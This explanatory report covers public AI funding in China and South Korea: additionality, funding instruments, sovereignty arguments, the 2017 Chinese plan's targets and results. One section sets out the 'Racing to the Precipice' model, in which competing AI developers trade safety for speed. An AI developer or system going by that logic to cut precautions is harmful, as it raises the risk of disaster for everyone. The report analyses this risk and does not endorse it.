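# Government spending on AI research and the pace of AI development: the national plans of China and South Korea

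## What does it mean for public money to speed up AI?

Governments support the building and use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems through grants, computing power, loans, shareholdings, purchases and tax relief. China has had a national AI strategy since 2017, and South Korea has run a state-backed contest since 2025 to build general-purpose AI models at home. Officials in both countries, as in many others, expect such spending to bring capable AI sooner, or to bring it to their own country. Both expectations are hard to check because the firms and researchers who receive public money would have done something without it, and it is hard to know what.

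Motif Technologies, a South Korean start-up of about 30 people, illustrates the difficulty. In February 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT admitted it to the national foundation model project, a government contest. According to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call*, the ministry promised Motif's consortium 768 Nvidia B200 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, reported a further 1.75 billion won for building datasets and 10 billion won for joint data purchases. In July Motif released Motif 3, a model that anyone may download. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysts' newsletter, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) judged it the best open model from outside China.

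Without the ministry's chips, Motif would probably have trained a smaller model, trained it later or looked for another backer. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million, and Motif had raised only $17 million from investors in total. Additionality is economists' term for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without public money. Estimating it requires some judgment about what would have happened without the money, which nobody can observe.

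### The inputs of AI progress

Public money can speed up AI only through the inputs developers need to build it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute (the computing power for training and running models), algorithms and data. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about two and a half times a year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Researchers are also an input, since they devise the algorithms and choose the experiments.

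The inputs depend on one another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. The 88 percent figure relies on extrapolation and is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have performed at large scale, but it suggests that much of what looks like algorithmic progress was a by-product of growing compute.

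*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains an extreme version of this idea. Let T stand for training compute, A for the quality of the available algorithms and C for capability. While A is smaller than T, capability rises in proportion to A. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until someone supplies more compute. This amounts to

C = T × min(A, T).

With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 leaves C unchanged. If this held, a ministry that paid only for algorithm research would soon be paying for ideas that nobody in the country had the compute to use. The real constraint may be looser. According to the same work, researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because their compute was growing, in which case researchers with less compute might have looked for different algorithms.

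### How states pay

States have many ways to supply these inputs, and most of them can support either research or the adoption of existing AI.

| Instrument | What the state does | Input it reaches | Research or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Pays a university, institute or firm for a project | Researchers and algorithms, sometimes compute | Research |
| Free or subsidised compute | Lends GPUs or pays the rent on them | Compute | Either |
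| State investment fund | Buys shares in a firm or lends to it | Whatever the firm buys, often compute | Either |
| Procurement | Buys an AI product for public use | None directly; the seller may reinvest the revenue | Mostly adoption |
| Access to government data | Shares public records with developers | Data | Either |
| Research tax credit | Cuts the tax bill of firms that do research | Whatever research the firm chooses | Research |
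| Talent scheme | Pays to train or recruit specialists | Researchers | Mostly research |
| Adoption subsidy | Helps firms buy AI tools | None directly | Adoption |

South Korea's contest combined several of these. Kan and colleagues report that in the first round the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips from two contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, and distributed them to the other three. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly on books, news articles and broadcasts, which all the teams shared along with some government records. It also offered each company about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from overseas, but only Upstage tried to. Free compute does not show up as cash in a company's accounts, but it is worth a good deal. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* that a ministry official put the rent for the contest's third round at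 about 40 billion won per team for six months.

Investment funds work on a larger scale. China's guidance funds are state-backed and buy stakes in companies, as venture capital funds do. South Korea's nearest equivalent is the National Growth Fund, which the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025) describes as a five-year programme for strategic industries. In November 2026 its managers approved 2.2 trillion won for a company that Hyundai Motor Group had set up to buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to the group's carmakers. Loans make up about four-fifths of the package and equity the rest, according to Choi's *Korea backs Hyundai AI project in W4.3tr growth fund approvals* (2026). The state is providing 1.22 trillion won from a fund for strategic industries, and Hyundai affiliates and private lenders are providing the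 remainder.

Inputs that a government pays for can go unused. In September 2026, only 51.8 percent of the 10,104 GPUs that the South Korean government had allocated were in use, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*.

Official statistics separate research from adoption more strictly than political speeches do. Most countries follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), under which research and development must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Work on a new and more efficient algorithm qualifies, but using existing software for a new purpose does not, nor does customising a product for a client unless the work adds knowledge that significantly improves the underlying program. A subsidy that helps a factory buy a ready-made inspection system therefore pays for adoption. Policies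 like China's AI Plus, which aims to spread AI through industry and public services, also mostly pay for adoption.

National AI models don't fit the definition neatly. The manual excludes copying, imitation and reverse engineering, and it requires a firm's findings to be new to the firm and not already in use in its industry. A team that matches a foreign model using published methods may do little research in this sense, however large its computing bill. A team that must work out what a foreign laboratory keeps secret is harder to classify. Large chip purchases also tend to serve more than one purpose. Hyundai's companies will both train and run models on their GPUs. DigitalToday reported that 6,376 of the 9,704 GPUs in one ministry programme will go to national projects and research support, while the cloud companies that install the chips will use the other 3,328 for their own commercial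 services.

Tax credits need separate treatment because the state does not pay them out of a budget. The OECD recommends measuring their cost as the revenue a government forgoes, assuming that firms' behaviour stays the same. This is a practical accounting rule, but because of that assumption, the figure cannot show whether the credit led to more research.

### Frontier, catch-up, papers and use

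Speeding up AI can mean different things. The most ambitious is moving the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given date, wherever they are developed. Catch-up is progress that brings a country or firm closer to the frontier without moving it. Programme names can blur this distinction. South Korea plans a "frontier AI project" for 2027, with 4.7 trillion won of state equity for 10,000 GPUs and training data. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes its aim as a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. Success would be catch-up, though still a considerable achievement for South Korea.

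Some catch-up would also happen without a national programme. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models developers with small budgets who get closer to the frontier because better hardware and algorithms benefit everyone. Economists use the term "spillover" for a benefit that research brings to people who did not pay for it. Leading firms can slow the process by keeping their methods and data secret, but in the model followers still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. An evaluator who credits a national programme with all of a country's catch-up will therefore overstate the programme's effect.

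The benefits of a model can also spill over to other companies. Motif released Motif 3 under a licence that allows free commercial use, and the telecoms company KT now sells access to the model without paying Motif, according to *엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프* (서, 2026), an interview with Motif's chief executive. This may still be a good result for a government that wants more AI in its economy.

Evaluators favour papers and patents in large part because they are easier to count than capabilities. In the Frascati scheme, they help to show that a project's results can be passed to other people, so they are reasonable evidence that research took place. They are much weaker evidence that anyone's models got better, because a programme can raise the number of papers just by rewarding publication, and firms that keep their best methods secret will hardly appear in the count.

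Wider use of AI is different from faster development. A country's hospitals and factories can quickly adopt AI built on foreign models even if the country makes no progress in building its own. Wider use may help development by providing revenue and data, but a study of adoption alone would not detect that effect.

### A step forward or a faster pace

A real gain in capability may be a one-time step or a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Suppose capability, or one of its inputs, grows as X(t) = X₀e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. A one-time step multiplies X₀ by a factor k and leaves g unchanged. Progress is then (ln k)/g years ahead of its old path, and this lead stays constant. A lasting rise in the rate increases g, so the lead grows every year.

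If training compute grows fivefold a year, a subsidy that doubles the size of one training run brings that run forward by about five months (ln 2/ln 5, or 0.43 years). A country behind the frontier falls further back if its training runs stay the same size. If a state pays each year for a run that starts at one-tenth the size of the world's largest, its run will be one-fiftieth the size of the largest after one year and one-250th after two. As chips improve, a fixed budget buys more compute, which makes up part of the difference, but the country would probably still fall further behind.

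Some investments permanently change the pace of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of an early photocopier, the Xerox 914, which permanently sped up research, though only slightly, by saving researchers trips to the library. It also describes a boost that fades, in which one generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, that generation improves its successor by only 1.5 times, and so on until progress levels off. A national computing centre could follow either pattern, depending on whether the state keeps renewing its chips. Many economists use "semi-endogenous" models of research, in which discoveries get harder to make as they accumulate. In these models, a permanent increase in the number of researchers raises growth only temporarily, but leaves knowledge at a higher level. For growth to stay faster, the research effort itself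 would have to keep growing at a faster rate.

### What would have happened anyway

The Hyundai package shows how little a ledger can reveal about additionality. The government fund puts in 1.22 trillion won, and the other 0.98 trillion comes from Hyundai affiliates and private lenders. If Hyundai would have bought nothing without the state, the whole 2.2 trillion won is additional, and the public money has drawn in 0.98 trillion of private money. This is crowding in. If Hyundai would have bought all 20,000 GPUs anyway, the state has merely replaced 1.22 trillion won of private finance and added nothing. This is complete crowding out. The accounts look identical in both cases. (Most of the package consists of loans, so the eventual cost to the state may be far below the headline sum, but that does not settle how many GPUs Hyundai would have bought.)

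Hyundai had already announced a 5.8 trillion won AI data centre as part of the project when Asia Business Daily reported in April that officials were considering low-interest loans from the fund. The timing is a hint that the project did not depend on a loan, though Hyundai may already have expected one, since it had signed a memorandum with the government in February on support for the investment. The money may also have affected the project's speed, size or location without determining whether it went ahead. Hyundai is building on reclaimed land in North Jeolla Province, and officials had been looking for regional investments to support, so the subsidy could increase investment in the province without increasing it in the country as a whole.

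Crowding in usually means that public money increases firms' own spending on research. A grant might do this by getting a project to the point where private investors can judge it. Nvidia's venture-capital arm first contacted Motif in July, after Motif had previewed the model it trained on state-provided chips, and Nvidia announced a planned investment in November. That sequence fits crowding in, although a capable team might have attracted an investor regardless. Governments can also require private money, as the South Korean project for 2027 does by making companies match the state's investment. In the United States, the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, is putting $75 million into open AI models for science alongside $77 million from Nvidia, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF, NVIDIA Back Ai2 in Development of Open-Source AI Models*. Matching guarantees that firms contribute,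 but their money may not be new, because a firm can count spending it had already planned.

Public spending can crowd out private research even when the state funds projects that no firm would have paid for. If chips or experienced researchers are scarce, a public programme bids up their price, and private laboratories get fewer of them for the same money. Economists have tried to measure both effects, mostly in industries older than AI.

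Rapid progress in a country that spends heavily on AI does not show that the spending worked. China, for example, has a large domestic market, many engineers and big technology companies, which could produce rapid progress and would also make a government more willing to invest. Officials also tend to back firms and fields that are already doing well. The South Korean ministry chose Motif over another applicant, Trillion Labs, partly because it rated Motif's technology highly, so any later gap between the two companies would reflect that earlier difference in technology as well as the 768 GPUs.

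Better evidence comes from comparing firms or cities that received support with similar ones that did not. A common method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over the same period. Its estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. The method can also make a transfer look like a gain. If a subsidised city attracts AI companies from its neighbour, the estimated effect will be positive even though the country has no more AI than before.

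## Why do governments say they should fund AI?

Officials in China and South Korea have mostly justified spending on AI by citing rivalry with other countries, national security and economic growth. Economists have an older argument for public funding, which is that private firms do too little research because much of the benefit goes to other people. What a government should fund depends partly on its reason for spending. A country that wants growth might do best by helping its factories adopt AI, while a country that fears losing access to foreign models has a reason to train its own.

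### China's 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan opens with international competition, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The council observed that the major developed countries had adopted AI strategies to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and concluded that China had to take the initiative too. It wanted a "first-mover advantage", but conceded that China still lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

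The council also described China's security situation as increasingly complex, and it wanted military and civilian researchers to share results and facilities. Such sharing gives other governments a reason to treat any Chinese AI laboratory as a military one, which could reduce China's access to foreign technology. In October 2022 the United States did restrict exports of advanced GPUs to China. A Chinese official could reply that the restrictions justify the plan, since a country that buys its chips abroad can lose its supply. Singer and Sheehan (2025) judge in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the controls had only a modest effect, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

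The plan's economic argument is that AI would be a "new engine" for an economy whose growth had slowed. The council expected AI to create new products and industries and change existing ones. But much of that gain comes from adopting AI rather than developing it. Chinese leaders had some reason to think the state could also build an industry. Singer and Sheehan point to 5G, the mobile network technology, in which Huawei and ZTE had advanced a long way with state backing. They add that Chinese leaders in 2017 understood AI mainly as a set of applications, such as speech recognition and industrial automation. 5G was probably a better precedent for that kind of AI than for the general-purpose models that came later.

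Public services are another reason. China's population was ageing, and the council expected AI to improve medical care, pensions, education, environmental protection and the courts. This is again mostly a reason to adopt AI. The same passage also covers "social governance", by which the council meant using AI to predict major events, warn of them early and "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". It considered AI irreplaceable for maintaining social stability.

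Systems like these watch citizens who have no way to refuse, and the council listed privacy violations among the risks of AI. It promised laws, ethical norms and security assessments by 2025, but rules written by the state would probably do little to restrain its own surveillance. The focus on surveillance may also have helped China's AI industry less than it seemed to. By 2022 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and according to Singer and Sheehan, many in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States. But the release of ChatGPT that November showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind in language models.

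Besides privacy, the council's list of risks included changes in employment, challenges to legal and social theories, and problems in international relations. It wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and treated the risks as problems for officials to manage while development continued at full speed.

Chinese leaders have weighed these aims differently over time. Singer and Sheehan find that the leadership puts growth first when it thinks Chinese technology is behind, and reasserts political control when it feels strong. It prioritized growth after ChatGPT's release. The economy had grown by only 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. In early 2025, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leadership's confidence in Chinese AI while the economy was still weak, so it now has competing reasons to reassert control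 and to prioritize growth.

### South Korea's shock and its aim of third place

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go in Seoul. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes how the defeat shocked the public and prompted the science ministry to set out a strategy for the AI industry. President Park Geun-hye announced about $860 million for AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, citing *Nature*, quotes her as calling the country lucky because "we have learned the importance of AI before it is too late".

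A Go match is weak evidence for a spending programme, because it showed what one well-funded company could do but not that a South Korean ministry could have done the same. President Park's defenders could answer that the country had neglected the field and needed something to draw attention to it. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* that South Korea was well behind other countries in AI and had invested little in it. The president also seems to have doubted that money alone would be enough. At the same hastily arranged meeting, she proposed a council to make research spending more productive, according to *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*.

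In his November 2025 budget speech, President Lee Jae Myung, who took office that year, asked parliament to triple AI spending so that South Korea could join the United States and China as one of the top three AI powers, according to eNCA's *South Korea to triple AI spending, boost defence budget*. He described the moment as critical for "national survival", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *South Korean president calls for aggressive AI spending in budget speech* (2025). The Asia Business Daily reported his argument that losing a day put a country a month behind in the industrial era and a year behind in the information era, but puts it a generation behind in the AI era. Two months earlier, Financial News had reported his warning that hesitation would lead to technological dependency, industrial decline and deeper inequality.

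Lee's claim about delay is rhetoric, and it would justify almost any budget. It also leaves out the spillovers that help followers catch up. A rank is also an odd goal in itself, because South Korea could take third place while falling further behind the United States, and its people could benefit greatly from AI even if it ranked tenth.

The government's case is better on growth and bargaining power. Officials put South Korea's potential growth rate, the pace the economy can sustain, at only about 1 percent, according to Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government*. IANS's *Lee vows bold investment in AI, future growth engines* (2026) reported that Lee presented AI investment as a way to raise that rate in his November 2026 speech. He has also said that he wants an "irreplaceable" country, which Theresia (2026), writing for the government, explains as one that no other country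 could substitute for. But South Korea already makes memory chips that the AI industry badly needs. Kim, Lee and Kim reported for Reuters that Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix were earning unprecedented profits from these chips, and that taxes on this boom were paying for the record budget. Officials therefore need to explain how a home-built language model would make the country harder to replace.

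Some South Korean scientists worry that the emphasis on AI will leave too little money for basic research in other fields. Gu Hyuk-chae, a vice minister of science, replied that the government's programmes also cover nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology, and that funding for basic research had risen, though he acknowledged that the increase was fairly small. Money Today calculates that the science ministry's AI budget is due to rise by 84 percent in 2027.

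### The fear of losing foreign models

Events in 2026 gave South Korean officials a more concrete reason to build AI at home. In April the American company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities as well as an expert. A few South Korean organisations, including Samsung, SK Telecom and the country's internet security agency, gained access in early June. On 12 June Anthropic cut off all foreign users of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on the orders of the US government. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) describes the order as an export control. Anthropic said the government believed one of the safeguards could be bypassed. The news site Semafor reported a fear that a group linked to China had gained access.

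The clampdown was brief, but it changed the argument. Ha Jung-woo, who runs the presidential AI council's daily work, said in August that export controls could return at any time. He said unequal access to the leading models could lead to "gaps in national capabilities", so South Korea had to keep its own ability to make them (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon compared frontier models to nuclear weapons. He noted that the United States had moved away from open models and thought that China might do the same (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). Other governments share the concern. Japan, Britain, Canada and the European Union are all paying for models and computing at home (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*).

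Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, agrees about the danger, but he told Nam that it would be extremely difficult for the national foundation model project to replace the leading foreign models. He would rather South Korea use its strength in chips to become a trusted partner with secure access. This would be much cheaper if it worked. But Samsung, one of the world's largest chipmakers, was among the companies that lost access in June, so making chips gave little protection then.

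A South Korean frontier model would also depend on the United States. Bae estimated that a Mythos-class model would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, at a hardware cost of about 3.5 trillion won. The US government already controls where Nvidia, an American company, may sell its best chips. Supporters of a national model can reply that this dependence is less fragile, because GPUs in a South Korean data centre would keep running after an export ban, whereas Anthropic's customers lost their models in a day. On this view, a national programme would give South Korea perhaps a few years before its hardware was too old to keep up.

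It is harder to say how good the substitute must be. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the national foundation model project set out to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading models, but that by September 2026 the government was reviewing the project's design. The frontier AI project, due to start alongside it in 2027, aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models. A ministry that needs only that level of performance can download the Chinese models, and nobody can take them back. This is a serious objection to building an equivalent from scratch. Bae's warning about China answers the objection only for future versions, though a government may also be unwilling to defend power grids and banks with a model trained by a foreign company.

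The sovereignty argument is more convincing for narrow purposes. In July Bae announced that the government would train existing South Korean models on security data and use them to look for vulnerabilities in public systems by the end of the year. Such a model could be worth having even if it were well behind Mythos, because it would still work if Washington cut off access again. But it would not put South Korean companies on an equal footing with competitors that had the best models.

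### What private firms leave undone

Economists usually justify public research funding by arguing that markets underinvest in research, without mentioning rivals. Richard Nelson made this case for basic research in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave it a more general form. Arrow treated invention as the production of information and argued that markets would produce too little of it. Research is risky, and insuring researchers against failure would weaken their incentive to succeed. Information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Society gains most from a discovery if everyone can use it free of charge, but then the discoverer earns nothing.

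Arrow's example is the discovery that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the full value, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance and everyone who tested related metals because of the discovery. Nobody could keep track of all these debts under any patent law. The problem is greatest in basic research, whose results are useful mainly in further research.

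Suppose, for example, that a firm's project would cost 100 million won and bring benefits worth 300 million, of which the firm could keep 80 million. The firm would turn it down, although society would be 200 million better off if it went ahead. A government grant of a little over 20 million would make the project worthwhile for the firm. If the firm could keep 120 million, it would go ahead anyway, and the same grant would not affect its decision.

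The Cato Institute (2020) disputes the case for public science, which it traces to the philosopher Francis Bacon. Bacon argued in 1605 that pure science depends on government money because no individual can capture its full benefits. Vannevar Bush drew on Bacon in 1945, when he urged the US government to keep funding science in peacetime. Both men assumed that government money produces science, science produces technology and technology produces growth. Cato argues that the evidence did not support this sequence in 1945 or earlier. Nelson also came to think it too simple. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he recalls a device at Bell Laboratories that worked as an amplifier, but not in the way its makers had predicted, which led the physicist William Shockley to return to the theory. But Arrow's argument does not depend on science coming first,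 only on firms keeping less than the full value of what they discover.

Private firms now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, which seems inconsistent with a general shortage of investment. The same puzzle exists for research as a whole. *R&D is a Huge Externality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from an estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, and asks why private firms still fund more research than governments do. Part of its answer is that owners can sell their companies at a price that reflects profits far in the future, so even an owner close to retirement has a reason to invest for the long term, while governments may care less about distant returns.

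AI companies evidently expect to keep enough of the return on large models to cover their costs, by keeping their methods secret and charging for access. The underinvestment argument therefore does little to justify subsidizing one more general-purpose model. But Arrow foresaw that the better a firm is at keeping its discoveries to itself, the less use everyone else gets from them. Public money could reduce that loss by paying for methods and models that anyone may use.

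Some kinds of AI research can also be underfunded even when total spending is large. Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, distinguishes spending the wrong amount on research from spending it on the wrong mix, and in AI the wrong mix is the more likely problem. Basic research may be underfunded, although perhaps less so than in other sciences. Nelson puts computer science among the fields where researchers seek deep understanding with practical problems in mind, so large companies have reasons to pay for some basic research themselves. They have the least reason to pay for results that would help every developer equally and that they could not keep secret.

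The case for giving university researchers compute is stronger. Arrow thought it important to try many different approaches early in a line of research, and suggested that governments could fund individual researchers as well as firms if they arranged equipment rental. Public GPUs for universities are a modern form of this idea. Universities also tend to publish what they find, which was one of Nelson's reasons for preferring them to company laboratories. But if some methods turn out to be useful only in very large training runs, researchers with a few hundred GPUs will not find them.

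Safety research fits the argument for public funding best. A company that publishes a better test for dangerous behaviour helps its competitors as much as itself, and if an AI system fails badly, much of the harm will fall on people who never bought it. Companies have some reason to pay for this work, since customers and regulators care about reliability, but they are likely to gain much less from it than society as a whole.

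The economists' argument is hard to reconcile with national ambition. A government can use taxes to recover some of the benefits that spread through its own economy, as the forum post points out, but none of those that go abroad. A large economy such as the United States therefore keeps more of the return on its research than South Korea would. And research most deserves public money when anyone can use the results, so funding it is a poor way to get ahead of a rival.

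A government cannot work out how much to spend on AI from high estimates of the return on research alone. Clancy, in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, estimates that research returns an average of about $5.50 of GDP for every dollar spent. That average covers all kinds of research, private as well as public, and the next dollar of subsidy for an AI company could return much less.

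Governments can also choose badly. Charles Hitch, in a comment printed with Arrow's paper, described how the US military had once made aircraft companies build prototypes at their own expense and fly them against each other. By the early 1960s it was choosing winners from drawings, which favoured optimistic promises and left no competition once it had signed the contract. South Korea may face a similar trade-off. According to Nam, vice minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters that the companies in the national contest believed a frontier model would require pooled resources. A single venture could carry out larger training runs, but the ministry would have no domestic rival to compare it with.

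### Rivalry and the race model

The simplest rivalry argument is that other countries will build powerful AI whatever one country does, so that country should not fall behind. Critics reply that each national programme gives the next country a reason to have one. There is some evidence for this. The State Council cited other countries' strategies in 2017, and South Korean officials now cite Mythos. Competition has also loosened rules. In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed that AI companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and outputs, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. The final version, in July, was softer. By then researchers and companies had objected, and leaders were anxious to catch up with the United States. Because those rules were mainly about controlling information, the episode is only indirect evidence that competition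 weakens protection against accidents.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the danger, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

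Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

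s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, and with μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Adding a third team raises it to 67 percent. If the two original teams halve their enmity instead, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. More information can increase the risk. If the two teams keep their original enmity but know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leader cuts safety when the rival is close.

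These percentages come from a model, not a forecast, and the model assumes that there is a single prize, that precautions always slow a team down and that no regulator can stop a reckless team. If work on safety also makes AI more useful, companies will have less reason to skimp on it. Still, the model shows how public money could matter. Funding a new contender increases n, and presenting AI as a matter of national survival may increase e. Joint projects between countries could lower both, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams.

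The same model can be used to argue that one's own country should move faster. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to full safety. A country far ahead can therefore be careful without being overtaken, and a subsidy that lengthens its lead makes a disaster less likely. This works only if the rival does not respond, because if both governments spend more and the gap stays the same, neither can be more careful than before. If the subsidy goes to the country in second place, it narrows the gap and increases the risk.

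The model also counts a success as 1 whether it comes next year or in thirty years, so it leaves out the harms of delay that Lee and the State Council stress, such as slow growth and too few services for an ageing population. People who think the chance of disaster is small will give these harms more weight, but those who think it is large can answer that most of the benefits would still be there after a delay, while a disaster might be impossible to reverse.

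A simpler reply for South Korea is that it is not in this race. A programme that aims to match Chinese open models has almost no chance of building the first very powerful AI, so it does not add a team in the model's sense. It could still affect the race by buying scarce chips, though probably not by much. But Ha also wants the country to "join the leading group", and if it did, it would become another competitor with a reason to cut corners.

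## What does China's 2017 plan set out to do, and how is it carried out?

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan sets three deadlines, each with a general aim and targets for the size of the industry. DigiChina translates them as follows.

| Deadline | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with the advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
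| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies and applications leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications, making China the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The State Council wanted China to catch up in AI by 2020 and to reach the frontier in some fields by 2025 and in AI as a whole by 2030.

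### Results against the goals

Industry minister Li Lecheng valued China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). By this official count, the industry was three times the plan's target size for 2025 and already above the target for 2030.

The passage that sets the targets does not define the core industry. Most of the later figures come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose job includes promoting the industry, and from a research institute under it, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

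Estimates of the AI industry's size differ too much to show whether China met its 2020 target. A vice minister put the core industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020), so it would have had to triple in a year to reach the target. The Internet Society of China had forecast a market of only 71 billion yuan for 2020, according to Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019). But CAICT put the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, twice the target, after growth of 15.1 percent (Xinhua, 2021). That growth rate implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, five times the vice minister's figure, so CAICT was probably counting a broader industry.

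The figures for 2024 also differ, but by less. CAICT's count was more than 900 billion yuan, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). Beijing's city government valued its own core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan and called this half of the national total, which implies about 700 billion (Beijing government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025)). Both are well above 400 billion, so China probably met the 2025 target early, unless officials have widened the definition since 2017, which they may have done. Applications make up 55 percent of the industry chain on CAICT's count, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026), and it is hard to separate AI products from ordinary products with some AI in them. ChatGPT also set off a worldwide boom five years after the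 State Council chose its targets, and that boom would have enlarged China's industry even without the plan.

The aims for technology are harder to check. The 2020 aim had a mixed result, since by the early 2020s China was level with the leaders in facial recognition but behind in language models. For 2025, the council asked only that "some technologies and applications" lead the world, and facial recognition alone might satisfy that. It also called for a major breakthrough in theory, but didn't define what would count as one. The council wanted the first AI laws and regulations in place by 2025 as well, and the 2023 rules on generative AI arguably meet that aim.

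The industry ministry set more precise targets for 2020 in a three-year action plan, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). It wanted facial recognition systems to identify people correctly more than 90 percent of the time in complex, moving scenes. Chinese speech recognition had to reach an average accuracy of 96 percent, and translation between Chinese and English had to be more than 85 percent accurate. The ministry did not specify a standard test for these figures, and a speech system can do well on clean recordings but badly in a noisy street. Data-centre chips had to perform 128 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, with more than 1 trillion for each watt of power. This target is the easiest to verify because anyone with the chip can measure its performance.

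### From the plan to a grant

The State Council put the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of the plan's research projects. In 2017, fifteen government and military bodies formed an office to coordinate the work, with 27 experts to advise them, according to Development Solutions' *China's '1+N' funding strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a study for the European Commission. Individual ministries then wrote their own plans. The education ministry issued its plan in April 2018 (translated in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*). The industry ministry chose 16 areas, including vehicles, medical devices and chips, and published application forms for companies seeking support (CSET's *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation*).

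Research money followed a formula that the council called "1 + N". The "1" was a new national programme for AI research, known as a megaproject. The "N" stood for existing programmes, which had to take on more AI work. The National Natural Science Fund, for example, opened two new categories in 2018, one for AI and one for cross-disciplinary information science. Development Solutions counts about 500 projects in the two categories that year.

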